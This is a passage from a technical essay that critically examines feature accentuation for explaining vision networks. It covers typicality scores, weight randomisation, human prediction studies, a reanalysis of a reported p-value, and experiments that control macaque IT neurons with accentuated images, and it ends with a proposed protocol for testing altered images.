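The path similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that low-level features may differ, since a visualisation can leave out a photograph's lighting and background. The low values in the middle layers are stronger evidence against this use of visualisations, because units there respond to parts of objects. They also stress that passing the test is necessary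 but not sufficient for trusting a method.

*Feature Accentuation* applied a similar test to its 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, using ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. The researchers accentuated each photograph towards its correct class and compared the accentuated image with the other photographs of that class. On average, the accentuated images correlated with the photographs more strongly than the photographs correlated with one another. The paper calls these images "super-natural".

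This result is much better than that of generic visualisations, but it is easier to obtain. The unaltered seed is a photograph of the class, so it would score about 1 without explaining anything. The penalty also keeps the activations in an early layer close to the seed's, which makes a high score in the early layers likely.

A simple model shows that a correlation above the natural level is a sign of typicality. Suppose a layer's activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and a pattern specific to that photograph, and that all the patterns are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The activations for two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If we double the shared pattern in one of them, the correlation rises to 2/(√5 × √2), or about 0.63. Any method that makes an image more typical of its class can therefore raise the correlation above the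 natural level, whether or not the added features influenced the network's response to the photograph.

A faithful alteration of an unusual photograph might even lower the correlation. If the network recognised a horse only by a rare watermark, a faithful alteration would strengthen the watermark, which most photographs of horses lack. Giving the horse a clearer mane and legs would score better, even though it would explain the network's response less well. The experiment excluded misclassified photographs, which are unusual in a similar way.

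The results for different values of λ also suggest that the score reflects how typical the altered image is of its class. A high λ kept the altered images close to their seeds but made them less similar to the class in later layers. Moderate values gave the greatest similarity. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that an altered image can score highly without staying faithful to its seed, because it can use routes that the network uses for other photographs. This is a drawback when the aim is to explain one photograph.

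A more direct check would measure how much of the increase in the target comes through units that already supported it. For the four-pixel photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the two units contribute 1.5 and −0.6 to the class score. After gradient ascent, they contribute 3 and 0, so the score rises by 2.1. The first unit, which already supported the class, accounts for 1.5 of this increase (71%), and the other 0.6 comes from removing the second unit's evidence against the class. If most of the increase came from units that were inactive in the photograph, the altered image would mainly show something that did not contribute to the original response.

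### Dependence on the weights

The photograph of a junco stopped changing once enough of InceptionV1's layers had been randomised. But the penalty's weight, λ, stayed the same throughout, and *Feature Accentuation* reports that the penalty came to dominate.

In the four-pixel network, the photograph stays unchanged only if λ is above about 3.6. Replacing the trained outgoing weights with random ones, 0.05 and −0.03, lowers this limit to 0.058. The photograph then changes at a λ of 0.03 but not at 0.1.

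A fairer test would adjust λ at each stage to keep the altered image, say, halfway between its smallest and largest possible distances from the seed. Using a fraction instead of a fixed distance also accounts for changes in scale when the randomisation reaches the penalty's layer.

Comparisons between altered images should also use only the changes to the photograph, found by subtracting the seed from each image. Suppose the pixels of a photograph have a variance of 0.04, and two networks add unrelated changes with a variance of 0.001 each. The correlation between the altered images is 0.04/0.041, or about 0.98, even though the changes are uncorrelated.

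The original network produced different images for different targets. The targets were the four classes that scored highest for the junco image, and each alteration moved the bird towards its target species. However, an adversarial perturbation also depends on the weights and the target, so this test cannot show that an alteration is meaningful to a person.

### Predicting the network's response

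An explanation should help people predict how a network will respond to images they haven't seen it process. Geirhos and colleagues prove that finding the images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation cannot guarantee this. Even if someone knows those images and the activations they produce, no method of predicting the unit's response to every other image can guarantee better accuracy than always guessing the midpoint between the two activations. This holds for neural networks and for several narrower kinds of function.

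For example, a unit might depend on one pixel and never respond less as that pixel gets brighter. Its response could stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white, or jump to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is no longer black. In both cases, white gives the highest response and black the lowest, but mid-grey gives almost 0 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how well people can predict responses to ordinary photographs.

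Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images strongly activate a channel in InceptionV1. Participants saw either generic visualisations of a channel or photographs that strongly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs.

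This experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave similar results. When participants saw a single reference image, accuracy was 65% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than other participants, so unfamiliarity with visualisations is unlikely to explain the difference. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing the new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations, so their figures show how much people can learn from the images under favourable conditions.

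People can recognise that two photographs share a feature without knowing which part of them causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked participants to predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit's activation. According to Fel and colleagues, each participant sees two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chooses the one that activates the unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 12,000 answers from 323 participants recruited online and two experts. *Feature Accentuation* cites both studies as evidence that photographs are more useful than generic visualisations.

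The accentuation researchers ran their own experiment on activations that a typical example might not explain. For each of 50 randomly chosen units in the layer mixed4e, they did the following:

1. They found the image crop that activated the unit most and used it as the dataset example.
2. From the 1,000 strongest activations, they took the crop least similar to that example in the layer's activations. This was the image to explain.
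3. They accentuated this image towards the unit.
4. They found two other crops about equally similar to the image being explained. One activated the unit strongly and the other did not activate it at all.

Participants had to choose which of these last two crops activated the unit more. Each group saw a different kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | Units for which it was best |
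|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3 | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9 | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4 | 4.98 | 22 |

The group sizes add up to 293, although the paper gives a total of 298. The last column adds up to 53 for 50 units, presumably because of ties.

Accuracy was much lower than in the study by Borowski and colleagues, but the tasks are not comparable. Here the two crops were similar by design, and the dataset example was deliberately unlike the image it was supposed to explain. This is reasonable for studying puzzling activations, but it makes the dataset example a weak baseline. Another strongly activating photograph that looked more like the image might have helped at least as much as the accentuation.

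### What the reported p-value compares

*Feature Accentuation* reports that accentuations improved predictions on average across features (p = .021, two-sample t-test), but it does not state which two groups the test compares. The surrounding discussion is about dataset examples, so a reader could easily assume that accentuations significantly outperformed these examples.

The published standard errors do not support this. The difference between two groups has a standard error of about √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. Accentuations beat dataset examples by 2.5 points and the no-explanation condition by 8.1 points, so neither difference is close to significant.

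However, the standard errors are probably too large. They match the formula √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the accuracy and n is the number of participants, to two decimal places. For the group with no explanation, for example, √(0.503 × 0.497/98) is 0.0505. This formula applies when each person answers one question, but the researchers excluded participants with unusually high or low accuracy, which makes sense only if each person answered several questions.

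If everyone answered all 50 questions, the meaning of the p-value depends on what the test treated as a separate observation:

- With each participant's average as one observation, the 2.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 1 point. That gives a p-value near .02, so the test could be comparing accentuations with dataset examples. The 8.1-point difference would give a far smaller value.
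- With each unit's average as one observation, p = .021 for the 2.5-point difference would require accuracy to vary between units by only about 5 points. Chance alone would produce that much variation with 98 answers per unit, so every unit would have to be almost equally difficult. For the 8.1-point difference, the variation would have to be about 17 points, which is more plausible. The test would then probably be comparing accentuations with no explanation.

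The phrase "on average across features" fits the second calculation better, but the published figures don't show which one was used. Even the first calculation would support only a limited claim. It treats participants as the observations, so it can show that a result should hold for new people, but not that it should hold for new units. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that accentuations help people, and weak evidence that they help more than photographs do.

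### Controlling neurons in macaques

If an accentuated image changes the activity of real neurons as intended, its effect extends beyond the network that produced it. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in two macaques, in face-selective areas of the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual region.

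Prince and colleagues recorded responses to 800 photographs and fitted an encoding model for each recording site. An encoding model predicts a site's firing from a weighted sum of a network's activations, and feature accentuation can use that sum as its target. They fitted one model using a standard ResNet-50 and another using an adversarially trained version. The two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

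For each model, they made 11 altered images from each of 10 seed photographs, with predicted responses ranging from below to above that of the original. The next day they showed the images to the same animal and correlated the predicted levels with the recorded firing. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the correlations across five sites in each macaque.

| Encoding model | First macaque | Second macaque |
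|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.711 ± 0.123 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 ± 0.116 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

The robust model's alterations emphasised the contours of faces, whereas the standard model's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also made images designed to raise one model's prediction and lower the other's. According to Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, the neurons fired more when an image was designed to raise the robust model's prediction and less when it was designed to raise the standard model's.

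A later study by Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the experiment to ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT cortex. It reports that most networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well but produced very different accentuated images. Images from adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The abstract does not give results for each network, so it supports the general pattern better than any particular ranking of the networks.

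Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how two models can predict equally well but control neurons differently. Fine patterns vary little between natural photographs, so a model can give them large, mistaken weights without making noticeably worse predictions. Gradient ascent follows the weights, so it changes those patterns.

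For example, suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of a broad pattern, and a model has learned weights of 1 for that pattern and 3 for a fine one. Across photographs, the two patterns have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The fine pattern adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 1 for the response, so the predictions are almost perfect. But an alteration of length 1 in the direction of the weights changes the broad pattern by 0.32 and the fine one by 0.95. The model predicts that the response will rise by 3.2, but it rises by only 0.32.

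This also explains why Wang and colleagues found that some models with poor control could still predict which images made by other models would work. The model in the example correctly predicts the effect of an image that changes only the broad pattern.

Other experiments suggest that robust models match the brain better. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used a robust ResNet-50 to design small changes to photographs, and these changes altered activity in macaque IT cortex. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) attacked models of human brain activity nearly two million times and reached a similar conclusion.

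A network can match human perception better than another does and still not match it closely. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) note that images can transfer from a network to the brain even if the two correspond only partly. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers matched individual participants' choices about half the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

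Under this design, the classifiers' agreement with participants had to average 50%, because exactly one of each pair agrees with any answer. Individual classifiers could still have been further from 50% than they were. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to generate the images, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

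None of these experiments measures how faithfully an altered image explains the network that produced it. If the standard ResNet-50 relies on fur and the neurons do not, a faithful alteration exaggerates the fur and fails to control the neurons. In the regression example, the altered image correctly shows that the model responds strongly to a fine pattern, and it fails in the brain because the model is flawed. The robust network's images work better on neurons, but that is not a reason to prefer them for understanding the standard network.

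### A test protocol for altered images

Editing the original photograph is the most direct way to find out whether an exaggerated feature influenced the network's response. The altered image helps identify what to edit, but how much each pixel changed is a poor guide to its influence on the response. In the four-pixel example, gradient ascent raises the first pixel from 0.9 to 1 and the second from 0.6 to 1. The second changes four times as much only because it started further from the maximum value of 1. Darkening either pixel by 0.1 in the original photograph lowers the score by 0.3.

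1. Choose the target, λ and the other settings using different photographs. Make the altered image, and check that the target stays within the range found in natural photographs. Repeat the procedure with randomised weights, adjusting λ each time.

2. Write down a specific prediction before making any edits. For the barber shop, it would be that smoothing the curtain's folds lowers the difference between the "truck" and "barbershop" scores more than similar edits elsewhere do.

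3. Edit the original photograph without using the network's gradients. Retouch it by hand, apply an ordinary blur, or photograph the scene again with a flat curtain. An edit that follows the gradient could lower the score through an adversarial perturbation, whatever happened to the folds. A generator might change other parts of the curtain at the same time.

4. Make control edits of the same kind, area and strength elsewhere in the photograph. Include other parts that the gradient map highlights, since these are the most serious alternatives. Suppose that smoothing the folds lowers the difference between the scores by 1.5, and 19 control edits lower it by between 0.1 and 0.6. If the folds were no more important than the other regions, the chance that they would have the largest effect of the 20 would be only 5%.

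5. Test the feature in the other direction. Add similar folds to a flat curtain in another photograph, and add an equally strong pattern of a different kind as a control. If the folds raise the "truck" score there but removing them from the original had little effect, the network responds to folds but may have had enough other evidence in the barber shop. Removing the folds together with the next most likely cue can test this.

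6. Repeat the procedure on many photographs, including some chosen at random, and report the predictions that failed. Have different people propose the edits after seeing the altered image, the gradient map or only the original photograph. If all three groups choose equally effective edits, the altered image has not helped them to find the cause.
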